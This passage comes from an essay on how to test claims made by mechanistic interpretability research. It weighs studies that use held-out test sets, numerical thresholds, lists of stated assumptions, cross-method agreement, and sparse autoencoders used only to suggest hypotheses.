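Eftekharizadeh designed his study so that a method could fail. He divided his questions into three sets, one for developing a method, one for settling the remaining choices and one for the final test, which he analysed once. If a method failed the final test, he could not replace it with another, because trying methods until one succeeds gives little reason to trust the success. A fourth model, added later, did pass on one measure. However, the intervention had changed this model's activations by a different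 amount from the control, and Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this problem instead of adjusting the criterion.

However, his verdict on failures, "not established", is sensible but lenient. It means that even a very careful study can refute the evidence for a claim without refuting the claim itself.

### Thresholds and stated assumptions

Numerical thresholds prevent researchers from deciding after the fact that a result was good enough. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four of them for a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets, covering the network's outputs, its weights, the effects of changing a component and the effects of removing one. For the last two, the correlation between predicted and measured effects had to exceed 0.99.

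McCann admits that three of the four tests could not fail when he applied them to the network he had started from. He had built his description from that network's weights, so the weights had to match, and his method of predicting effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. The strict thresholds on these three tests were therefore worthless. Only the test of outputs could fail, and the network failed it with an error 1.74 times the limit.

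The thresholds made the failure clear when McCann applied the description to networks trained from other seeds, where the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. He supposed that the networks had learned the same thing in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting the mean would have, but after a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it did almost as well as on its own network. Fitting a rotation then also worked on nine versions of Pythia-70m, which is the kind of success Lakatos had in mind.

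In another paper whose title begins with *Position*, Lin and Liu argue that anyone who makes a causal claim should list the assumptions it depends on, test at least one, and say what follows if they fail. For SAEs they list four: that the dictionary recovers the network's own basis rather than an arbitrary rotation of it, that its features are indivisible, that each feature stands for a single concept, and that no causally relevant feature is missing. Readers can use such a list to see which experiments could undermine the claim. For example, anyone who had listed indivisible features as an assumption would have seen at once why meta-SAEs mattered.

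In an audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu found that none had a section on these assumptions. They judged that eight relied at least partly on a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the network's performance, instead of explaining why the result identifies the mechanism. They chose the papers by hand, and one person coded them. They also report that none of 30 further papers had such a section, but the two people who coded these saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, which are hardly enough to show what the papers contain. The argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, but it is limited because authors may choose to test the assumption least likely to fail.

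### Agreement between unlike methods

Two SAEs may agree because they are both SAEs, so agreement with a different kind of method would be stronger evidence. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) develops an early form of parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that are as simple as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors.

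If an SAE latent and a component found by parameter decomposition pointed to the same mechanism in a language model, a quirk of activations could not explain the agreement. But both methods reward using few parts per input, so both could be wrong where a network uses many parts at once. A behavioural test, or a probe with external labels, shares fewer assumptions with an SAE than parameter decomposition does.

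Researchers can also produce agreement by reconciling their methods. McCann examined each component of the bracket network with five methods and settled any disagreements before calculating the scores. In one case, a hand-written description used 15 neurons per layer while another method indicated that all 256 were involved, so he kept all 256. That was probably the right decision. But once researchers have adjusted several methods to one another, the methods' agreement is no longer independent evidence, as one would expect from Hacking's account. McCann at least published a log of the disagreements, so readers can see what changed.

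### Using SAEs only to suggest hypotheses

The *Position* paper on unknown concepts offers the most modest remedy. It argues that SAEs have failed at tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detection and steering, but have succeeded at finding concepts that nobody had named. For example, researchers might use an SAE to look for concepts that predict how many people click on a headline, and find that surprise is one. People can then label new headlines as surprising or not and count the clicks, which tests the hypothesis without the SAE.

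The authors drew this distinction after seeing the negative results, so it is a repair in Lakatos's sense, and its fit with those results is only weak evidence for it. They also acknowledge some positive results on concepts named in advance, which makes the distinction less sharp. It will be justified if, on new discovery tasks, SAEs keep outperforming serious alternatives, such as asking a language model to propose hypotheses from the same headlines.

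When SAEs are used this way to answer questions about the world, the charge mostly doesn't apply, because the final test doesn't involve the tool. It applies more to questions about a network. If an SAE or a transcoder suggests that a model represents a certain concept while doing addition, researchers can't check this by labelling headlines. They have to return to behaviour and interventions, and the intervention has to distinguish the pathway the network normally uses from one that the experiment has opened.
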